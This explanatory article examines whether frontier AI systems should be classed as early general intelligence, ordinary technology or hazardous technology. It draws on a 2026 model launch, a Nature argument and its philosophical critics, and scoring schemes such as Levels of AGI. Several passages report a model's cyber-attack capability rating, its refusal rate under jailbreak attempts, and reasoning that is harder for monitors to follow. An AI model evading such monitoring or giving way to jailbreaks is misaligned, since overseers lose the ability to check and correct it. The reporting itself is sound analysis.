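# How frontier AI systems are classified: early general intelligence, ordinary technology or hazardous technology

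## What is being classified, and the three labels

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which developers make by training a very large neural network to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The public knows them mainly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The people who study, build and regulate these models disagree about how to classify them, and three labels are common. Some call them proto-AGI, an early or incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Others call them ordinary technology, meaning either a kind of software or something on the scale of electricity. Others, including the companies that make the models, call them hazardous.

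People applied all three labels to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in less than two weeks in September 2026. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, the top level of cyber danger in the company's safety rules. Two days later, at the launch briefing, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". By the following week, OpenAI was selling Astra to businesses at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sales page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, also mentions the Critical rating.

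AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither he nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang had offered a definition in March, the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he left it out of his September post, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Brockman was vaguer than the headlines about him. At the briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the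 one before it or the one after.

A statement like that is hard to check without knowing what "Astra" refers to and what the label means.

### Model, product and agent

The term "frontier AI system" covers at least three things. One is the model, which is strictly a very large set of numbers (its weights), fixed during training, together with the code that runs them. It takes text or an image as input and produces text. It does not run between calls, and its weights do not change with use.

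A product is what a customer can buy or log in to, and it combines the model with an interface, a price, account rules and filters that block some requests. OpenAI sells Astra inside ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Enterprise access is off until a company's administrators turn it on, and they can restrict which websites and applications Astra may open.

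An agent is the model run in a loop with tools. For example, if the task is to draft a tax return, the software around the model (the harness) sends it the task, a picture of the screen and a list of possible actions. The model outputs an action, such as a click on a field. The harness performs the click and sends back a new picture. The loop repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished or the loop reaches a limit on time or cost. The harness also determines how much of the model's earlier work is included in its input. The same model in a different harness is a different agent, as when the company Cognition put Astra into the harness of its coding agent Devin on launch day.

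It is hard to divide the credit between these layers. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside Astra and reported a 1.9-fold gain in speed from the two together. Harnesses can also hurt performance. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the "skills" his staff had painstakingly written for earlier models, instructions on the right way to do things at OpenAI, now make Astra perform worse. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. When asked whether Astra was a model release or a product release, Brockman said the two "blur together", though he put the model first.

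Classifying an AI system requires separating the model from the agent built on it, because a label can be true of one and false of the other. Brockman's interviewer, for example, suggested that real general intelligence would have to keep learning after its training ends. The bare model fails that test because its weights don't change, but an agent that writes notes to itself and reads them later arguably passes. Brockman regards the choice between weights and a scratchpad as an implementation detail. If he is right, the candidate for AGI is the agent rather than the model.

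The Critical rating has the same complication, because OpenAI assigns it to the model "with the right tools and access", which describes an agent. The exploit results that OpenAI charted come from the version with Daybreak Blue access, a programme for approved cyber defenders. The default product blocks the most advanced cyber work, so ordinary subscribers use a model rated Critical without access to much of the capability behind that rating.

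A system should be classified by its own achievements, though it is tempting to pool those of several systems. Within days of the AGI statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra only formalised and checked it. Any credit for producing the proof therefore belongs to that model rather than to Astra.

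### The labels as claims

The proto-AGI label is the falsifiable claim that current frontier systems can take on nearly the whole range of human cognitive tasks, though their performance is still uneven and in places poor. Breadth and level of performance are separate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the examples of the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He also reports that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, so two people can agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

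Brockman and Huang claimed AGI itself, not just proto-AGI. OpenAI has described AGI in at least two ways, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to both in Information Age. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, law and what a society chooses to reward, and "smarter" leaves open which humans, at what, and with which tools. In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales bet that Astra fails at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but that would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything, because the proto-AGI label already allows for gaps. Unless the label's defenders say how many gaps, and of what kind, would be too many, no failure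 could count against them.

People switch between a narrow and a broad meaning of "ordinary technology." In the narrow sense, Astra is ordinary technology because it is a software product with a price list. But the fact that a product is for sale doesn't show how capable it is, how fast it will change an economy or how much damage it could do.

The broad reading comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like electricity and the internet. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they insist that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that AI's abilities affect society only after people turn methods into products, adopt those products, and rearrange their work around them, and that the later steps are slow. In a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal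 Technology*, Narayanan places large language models at the stage of methods and an AI code editor at the stage of products, and warns of a "big gap" between the two.

This claim would be false if AI's effects outpaced the slow reorganisation of work, however capable or incapable the models are. OpenAI claims something close to this on the same sales page that makes the narrow reading obvious. It says most AI systems require businesses to prepare data, redesign workflows and build custom integrations before they deliver value, and that Astra "changes that". This is a vendor's pitch made within days of launch, so it is weak evidence, but it is the right kind of claim to test the broad reading against.

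The third label, hazardous technology, means that a system could, in some realistic configuration, do severe damage or help people do it. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whereas risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A tank of chlorine beside a swimming pool is a hazard whether or not anyone guards it, but the risk depends on the lock, the valve and the number of people downwind.

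OpenAI made claims about both Astra's hazard and its risk. It rated the hazard Critical because Astra, with no human directing it step by step, can discover unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. It based the decision to release Astra on the risk, which it believes its safeguards "sufficiently minimize". Watching the model break into hardened systems in a laboratory is enough to establish the hazard, but estimating the risk requires asking who will try to misuse the model, what will stop them and how often those safeguards will fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to persuade the model to break its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement lowers the risk without changing the hazard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to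 monitor than its predecessor's, which raises the risk, again without changing the hazard. Someone who stole the model's weights would have its hazardous capabilities with few of the safeguards, which is presumably why the company's precautions include encrypting the saved copies.

### Why one system can carry several labels

A system can be broad in ability, slow to change the economy and dangerous in the wrong hands, so these claims are compatible. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did, and normally sets off an arms race between attack and defence. On that reading, a serious hazard doesn't count against the ordinary-technology view, though an ungovernable one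 might.

The labels look like rivals because each combines several separate judgments about AI. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for sorting public talk about AI, scores each outlook on valence (is AI good or bad), effectiveness (how well does it work) and trajectory (how fast will it improve, spread and have effects). Two of the outlooks, Hype and Doom, agree that AI is powerful and moving fast, and disagree only about whether that is good. In most outlooks effectiveness and trajectory rise and fall together, but the one Morris calls Normalcy combines moderate effectiveness with slow change. Morris thinks Normalcy underestimates the pace. Part of her evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed and then withheld after the model found large numbers of critical security flaws. Mythos is good evidence of a hazard and of quick technical progress. It is weaker evidence about how quickly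 society will reorganise itself around AI, which is what the ordinary-technology claim mostly depends on.

Market reactions can be misread in a similar way. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first day of trading after Huang's post. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg to look at real interest rates. By his rule of thumb, they should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth that people expect, and Astra barely moved them. Because investors price growth, their muted reaction is evidence against the idea that Astra will soon transform the economy, but it provides very little evidence about how broad Astra's abilities are.

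Each of the three labels can be used to describe AI now, to predict what it will be in the foreseeable future, or to prescribe how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they intend their own thesis in all three ways.

| Label | Description | Prediction | Prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-AGI | Today's systems have broad ability at an uneven level | Further work on such systems will close the gaps | Prepare for machines that match people at most cognitive work |
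| Ordinary technology | AI is a tool, and its effects depend on how people adopt it | The effects will build up over decades | Keep control of it without drastic policy |
| Hazardous technology | Some systems could already help cause severe harm | Later systems could cause more | Demand safeguards that match the danger |

Each step from description to prediction to prescription needs its own argument. Thompson grants that the description of AI as normal fits much of the evidence, then asks what happens if AI systems begin to build better AI systems. That would undermine the prediction but not the description. Sometimes the prescription comes first, as when OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, knowing only that the model might reach Critical, and confirmed the description weeks later. That order seems sensible for a hazard, because proof can come only after the harm has happened.

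### What turns on the label

Of the three labels, AGI has attracted the most attention and triggers the fewest rules. It used to matter in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, though Brockman's interviewer at Stratechery believed the relevant clause was gone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed in Information Age, but added that the term is not so meaningless to a company that must "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The label changes what investors will pay for and what users trust an agent to do unsupervised.

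The ordinary-technology label matters because of its implications for policy. Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are fundamentally disagreements over whether AI is a normal technology. If it is, existing institutions have time to adapt, and drastic intervention would be a mistake.

Within weeks, the hazard label led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, isolate its training systems more strictly, limit who could use the advanced cyber functions, and put automatic monitors on the model's actions. The company warns that the monitors may halt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

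The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) describes how little public authorities could have done before the launch. An American executive order of June lets developers voluntarily show a model to federal agencies for up to 30 days before launch, but expressly does not authorise licensing. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The rules also differ in what they cover. The American scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified benchmark, while a European duty to report exploited security flaws within 24 hours falls on makers of "products with digital elements". No authority in either jurisdiction cleared Astra for release, and OpenAI was bound only by the classification it had written and applied itself.

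## The argument that current systems already have general intelligence

Brockman and Huang said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but they didn't define it. Seven months earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had made the same claim with a definition and an argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist wrote the piece as an invited comment for *Nature*, and other philosophers began criticizing it within days.

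They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as people show how much is sufficient.
3. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
4. People infer each other's intelligence from what they say and do, and should judge machines by the same standard.
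5. Current large language models produce the kind of evidence that would settle the matter for a person.

Conclusion: current large language models have general intelligence.

### The premises and the evidence

Chen and colleagues assume premise 1. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a thread on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran calls this the important step. Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper on thinking machines inspired the *Nature* comment, had a precise idea of a universal computer, one that can do whatever any other computer can. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. He may be right, but the argument can still work if human intelligence isn't universal, because it relies only on the breadth that people actually have.

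Premise 2 starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. The comment sets no exact threshold, which it considers arbitrary, but the definition clearly includes people and excludes pocket calculators.

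Premise 3 rules out requirements that people couldn't meet either. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, quotes Chen as saying that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." The word "individual" helps his case, because no single person is good at everything. But it also creates a problem for him, because most adults share a large core of easy abilities, and a model that fails unpredictably at these is worse at them than an ordinary individual, however well it does at physics. A commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), another philosophers' thread, complains that the standard drops whenever this suits the argument. Models have memory and computing power that no person has, so he likens the comparison to firing a cannonball, comparing its path with a bird's and claiming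 to have achieved flight.

Premise 4 is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a new colleague solves an unfamiliar problem, explains the solution and answers follow-up questions, people conclude that she is intelligent without examining her brain. No single performance proves it, but the evidence accumulates, and Chen and colleagues think it should accumulate in the same way for a machine.

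They sort that evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the level of the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and guesses whether they are talking to a human. In a March 2025 study, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The comment places frontier models in the first two tiers and says the third is not required for general intelligence, since hardly any people reach it.

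The Turing-test result is weak evidence. Judges who pick the machine over real people are responding to something other than what distinguishes the two. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Eugene Goostman, a much cruder chatbot, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges. The expert-tier evidence is harder to dismiss because a mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of a judge's impressions. If the Navier–Stokes solution from OpenAI's internal model holds up, it might even belong in the third tier.

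### Generality without a high level

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this claim before the *Nature* comment did. In 2023, when chatbots still made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, they argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI already existed. They compared these systems with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its users could program it for almost anything, and later computers improved on its performance without adding a new kind of generality.

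"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" lists five respects in which the models of 2023 were general. They covered any topic that people had written about online, and performed many tasks, from summarising to customer support. They could work with images and in some cases sound, video or robot sensors. They conversed in dozens of languages. Most importantly, they could take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Users can therefore give a language model tasks that its designers did not anticipate, whereas engineers had to build older systems for specific tasks chosen in advance.

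Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it would let a machine do all the others. Predicting the next word well requires much knowledge of the world as well as grammar. In people, by contrast, brain damage can destroy language but leave mathematical, chess and musical abilities intact.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a strong case for generality but deliberately leave the level of ability open. They want to score models on many dimensions instead of giving a yes or no answer. But they describe the models as competent at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as it can be put into natural language and its results can be measured. Those two conditions exclude much of what people are good at, such as noticing that a colleague is upset or learning a trade by watching. A system could meet their description and still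 fall well short of the "almost all cognitive tasks" in premise 2.

Some researchers have chosen weaker labels. After testing an early version of GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft called their 2023 paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they reported that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, but they described it as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Sceptics usually answer such claims with an argument that the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

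Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme gives a more cautious classification. Its table, as reproduced by ESSEC Metalab, lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The next level, "Competent", requires at least the median performance of skilled adults. The table places the best language models of the time at that level only as narrow AI, for tasks such as writing short essays.

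The label "proto-AGI" implies both that a model has broad abilities and that it will lead to AGI, because a prototype is normally an early version of something that later works. A model could have that breadth without ever leading to AGI.

### Whether the models understand anything

According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the *Nature* comment answers ten objections. The best known is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns without understanding them. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and others. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus can make small talk, but when a bear threatens one islander and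 she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

A current chatbot would probably give the islander sensible advice. It has been trained on many descriptions of sticks, and the newest models also learn from images and from practice on problems with checkable answers. Bender can reply that good advice still doesn't amount to understanding. That reply is consistent, but it changes the objection, because the octopus originally showed that a system without meaning would fail at something. If the system succeeds and still lacks meaning, then premise 5 stands and Bender is disputing premise 2, which doesn't refer to meaning.

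Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models merely parrot their training data by pointing to new, unpublished mathematical problems that models have solved. Their critics say that models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. One commenter at Leiter Reports offers original proofs and "Eleanor Rigby" as cases of extrapolation. Another replies that the distinction is hard to apply to models, because they represent input in a space with so many dimensions that practically every new input lies outside the region the training examples cover.

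The mathematical results themselves are more informative. Models have solved several open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A paper on that work, quoted by a commenter in the thread, cautions that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems it answers, and that some earlier AI solutions thought to be new were already in the literature. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao for a similar view, that the results come mostly from rapid search and recombination of known techniques. This is a good reason not to call the models mathematical geniuses, but it barely weakens the *Nature* argument, which requires only the level of a competent expert.

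Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law who runs the blog, has a more specific worry, based on legal scholars' finding that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He suggests that this is because the models learn from written opinions, which often leave out the political or practical considerations that judges act on. A commenter asks whether this shows a lack of intelligence or just ignorance. It sounds more like ignorance, since a bright student who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

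### Whether behaviour is enough

Several philosophers reject the comparison with other people in premise 4. Tim Maudlin, writing at Daily Nous, uses an old counterexample: a look-up table so large that it contains a good reply to every possible conversation would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. He adds that an inference to the best explanation must use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. For example, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but she can no longer rely on its appearance once she learns that the shop also stocks convincing fakes.

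The look-up table refutes the idea that intelligence *is* behaviour. But Chen and colleagues also treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and the table would have to be larger than the visible universe. No language model can be such a table, so it must produce its answers by some cleverer method than looking them up. Maudlin responds that language models prove an unintelligent system can manage with far less space, but this assumes they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument about fakes is stronger. Engineers built these systems to produce humanlike text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence in them than it would be in an alien. A correct proof of a new theorem is better evidence than a charming conversation.

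Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes the asymmetry explicit. Vannacci argues that intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do, because nobody fully knows how the human mind works, whereas the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction is enough to explain what language models do. This seems to confuse the training procedure with what the finished network does. Engineers know the procedure, but that doesn't tell them how the network proves a theorem. Bergen, one of the four, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a complete account of the network's arithmetic wouldn't rule out intelligence, just as a complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't show that she can't think.

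The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, goes further and says that the question isn't one of evidence. Stage magicians such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so their tricks are simulated magic no matter how good they get. Feser argues that computers likewise only simulate intelligence, however good their answers, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. For him, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He holds that doing mathematics or science normally follows from intelligence but isn't what intelligence is, just as being clear and liquid normally follows from being water but isn't what water is.

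One of Feser's readers asks him to name a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never manage. Naming one would give his theory a testable prediction. Otherwise the theory is compatible with any result a model could produce, and a government or an employer could ignore it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call Feser's criticism prescriptive, because it demands a particular construction in addition to passing the test. They think a critic who finds the test too easy should amend it. Feser can fairly answer that they are assuming some test would be enough.

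Quattrociocchi and colleagues have the most useful version of the complaint because they support it with an experiment. Researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models gave confident verdicts even where the input made the uncertainty explicit. This difference isn't visible in the final ratings, but it is a difference in behaviour, so even someone who accepts premise 4 has to count it against the models.

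### Bodies, goals and learning

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputes the idea that engineers can separate a pure form of intelligence from bodies, emotions and caring about what happens. People learn by seeking things out and intervening in the world, whereas a language model begins by predicting text that other people wrote. She thinks this difference shows in the models' mistakes. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems, such as mentioning that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse, although people who can do the arithmetic usually ignore such remarks.

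Chen and colleagues reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that paralysis did not diminish the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence. At Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that Hawking always had a body and used it to pursue his own goals. Conner understands the usual argument for embodiment to be that intelligence depends on getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. His criticism of the Hawking example is fair, but an AI agent can do both without a body when it runs a program, reads the error message and fixes the bug.

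In the same thread, Daniel Story points out a more awkward problem, which is that the paper defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then treats any mention of motor skills as bias towards humans. One reply is that only "cognitive" tasks count, but Feser objects that the paper never defines the word, and that its definition is circular if "cognitive" only means "requiring intelligence". The dispute over embodiment therefore depends on which tasks count towards general intelligence. Mitchell's evidence about kiwis doesn't depend on this, because everyone agrees that arithmetic counts, but the test needs to be repeated on newer models.

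Both sides agree that language models don't form independent goals. The *Nature* comment compares them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations, and a commenter at Leiter Reports argues that without this ability the "general" part of the intelligence belongs to the user. Calling the oracle intelligent doesn't answer them, because they can accept that it's intelligent but deny that its intelligence is general. Another commenter thinks the limit is largely commercial, because companies don't want products that pursue surprising aims of their own. He is probably right about the motive, but the models still lack the ability.

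Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. The comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Elisa Freschi, at Daily Nous, finds this unconvincing because a language model needs so much more data than a child. She takes this as a sign that the child recognises a pattern, while the model relies on the volume of data.

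The chess analogy works as a defence of the skills a model already has, but not of its ability to acquire new ones, and learning quickly from a few examples is itself a cognitive task that people are good at. The better defence is in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from two or three examples in its prompt. Researchers can measure how far that compensates for the slow training. But Bach's own standard is too high for this argument, because he describes a system that learns and reasons "much better than us", which is more than human-level intelligence requires.

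Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. This is an odd objection to *human-level* intelligence, because matching an experienced AI researcher at his own work is a high level for a human. His objection that current models can't keep learning is stronger. David Duffy, at Daily Nous, compares chatbots to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who can't recall earlier conversations but whom nobody would call unintelligent. But such patients struggle to hold down most jobs. If an agent's notes to itself turn out to be a poor substitute for learning, that will count against its depth in any work that takes months to learn.

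### What depends on the definition

The philosopher P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles* (2026), thinks the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is itself flawed. He says people adopted "AGI" as a name for something beyond ordinary AI because "AI" had come to cover every kind of machine learning. So when Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", they bring in associations with film robots that they didn't argue for and don't want. Human-level intelligence is also, in his view, a loose collection of related abilities, so AI has it in one sense but not in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly object to ranking minds on a single scale. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, which would give it no single place on that scale.

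Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the *Nature* article lowers the standard for general intelligence. They point to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is more demanding and makes goals and robustness part of the meaning. But an older definition isn't necessarily correct, and someone who prefers premise 2 has made no factual error.

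The disagreement looks different once each side's extra requirement is written next to the facts:

| Requirement | Who insists on it | What the facts say |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of cognitive ability | Chen and colleagues | Breadth is hard to deny; depth is uneven |
| Dependable performance in unfamiliar situations | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | In dispute, and testable |
| Efficient and continuing learning | Bach and Goertzel | Slow in training, quick within a prompt, weights fixed afterwards |
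| Goals of its own | Conner | Absent, as both sides agree |
| Real understanding, beyond any simulation of it | Feser | No behavioural test could settle it |

More data would help with the first three requirements but not with the last two, where people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about what to call it.

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. The researchers were forecasting what a method would achieve, not judging whether existing systems already qualified. Still, anyone who believed that AGI had already arrived would hardly have given that answer, so most respondents presumably had a stricter standard in mind than the one in premise 2. Their answers also predate the models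 of 2026, which get part of their ability from reinforcement learning and tools and so may not count as scaled-up versions of the 2025 approaches.

Judged by its own definition, the *Nature* argument is stronger than most of its critics acknowledge. Its weakest point is depth. Checking whether a model can do "almost all" cognitive tasks would require a list of the tasks an ordinary adult can do, a way to score the model on each, and a pass mark. Chen and colleagues offer none of these.

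## Scoring a system against a definition of general intelligence

Other researchers have tried to classify systems by turning a definition of general intelligence into a test. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme sorts systems into a grid, and a group headed by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has proposed a percentage score. OpenAI's charter bases its standard on paid work. The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Small choices can also decide the result, such as whether to count storing a memory and recalling it as one ability or two.

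### A grid of levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) adapts the levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars. It grades a system's performance against people's, and separately classifies the system as narrow (made for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). Software without AI, such as a calculator, is level 0.

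| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
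| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system's rating is the level it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. Out of 100 tasks, a model that beat the median skilled adult on 45 and fell just short on the other 55 would be Emerging, even if it excelled at the 45. Reaching the median on six more tasks would make it Competent. This rule kept the chatbots of 2023 at Emerging despite their competent essays and simple code, because Morris and colleagues judged them weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

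They based that judgment on published descriptions and their own experience with the systems. They say a firm classification needs a standard set of tasks, but they didn't propose one. They also didn't define "most". Under the grid, a system must reach a given level on most tasks, but they write in a footnote that the required share will probably be "a very high percentage". A model that reached the level on 60% of the tasks would meet the grid's wording but not the footnote's.

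The Emerging level compares a model with unskilled people, but every higher level compares it only with adults who already have the relevant skill. If the tasks include professional skills, hardly any individual would reach Competent, because an accountant can't usually draft a contract or read an X-ray. Competent therefore requires more than the individual human-level ability that Chen and colleagues had in mind, and Emerging covers a very wide range below it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still rates the systems of about 2024 as Emerging. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to the two-way split between narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered.

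The grid is more useful for sorting out what people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI in the Emerging row and OpenAI's economic version in the Virtuoso row. Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may have different rows in mind.

Placing Astra itself on the grid would require the missing list of tasks. Morris and colleagues want evaluators to keep extending that list, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no established procedure for revising it. Whoever maintained the list could keep a model at one level, or move it up, by choosing which tasks to add.

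### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides tasks and marks for scoring a system. By its definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper breaks down those abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the basis for most major IQ tests.

Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. For example, if people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on others, that suggests the tests measure a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains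 worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
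| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
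| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total is 9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 57. Of its 30-point gain over GPT-4, 10 points come from images and sound, 7 from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. Retrieval stayed at 4 because both models often invented facts. One sample question used to test for this is about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never campaigned.

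Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect people to grade systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also lets two graders reach different totals.

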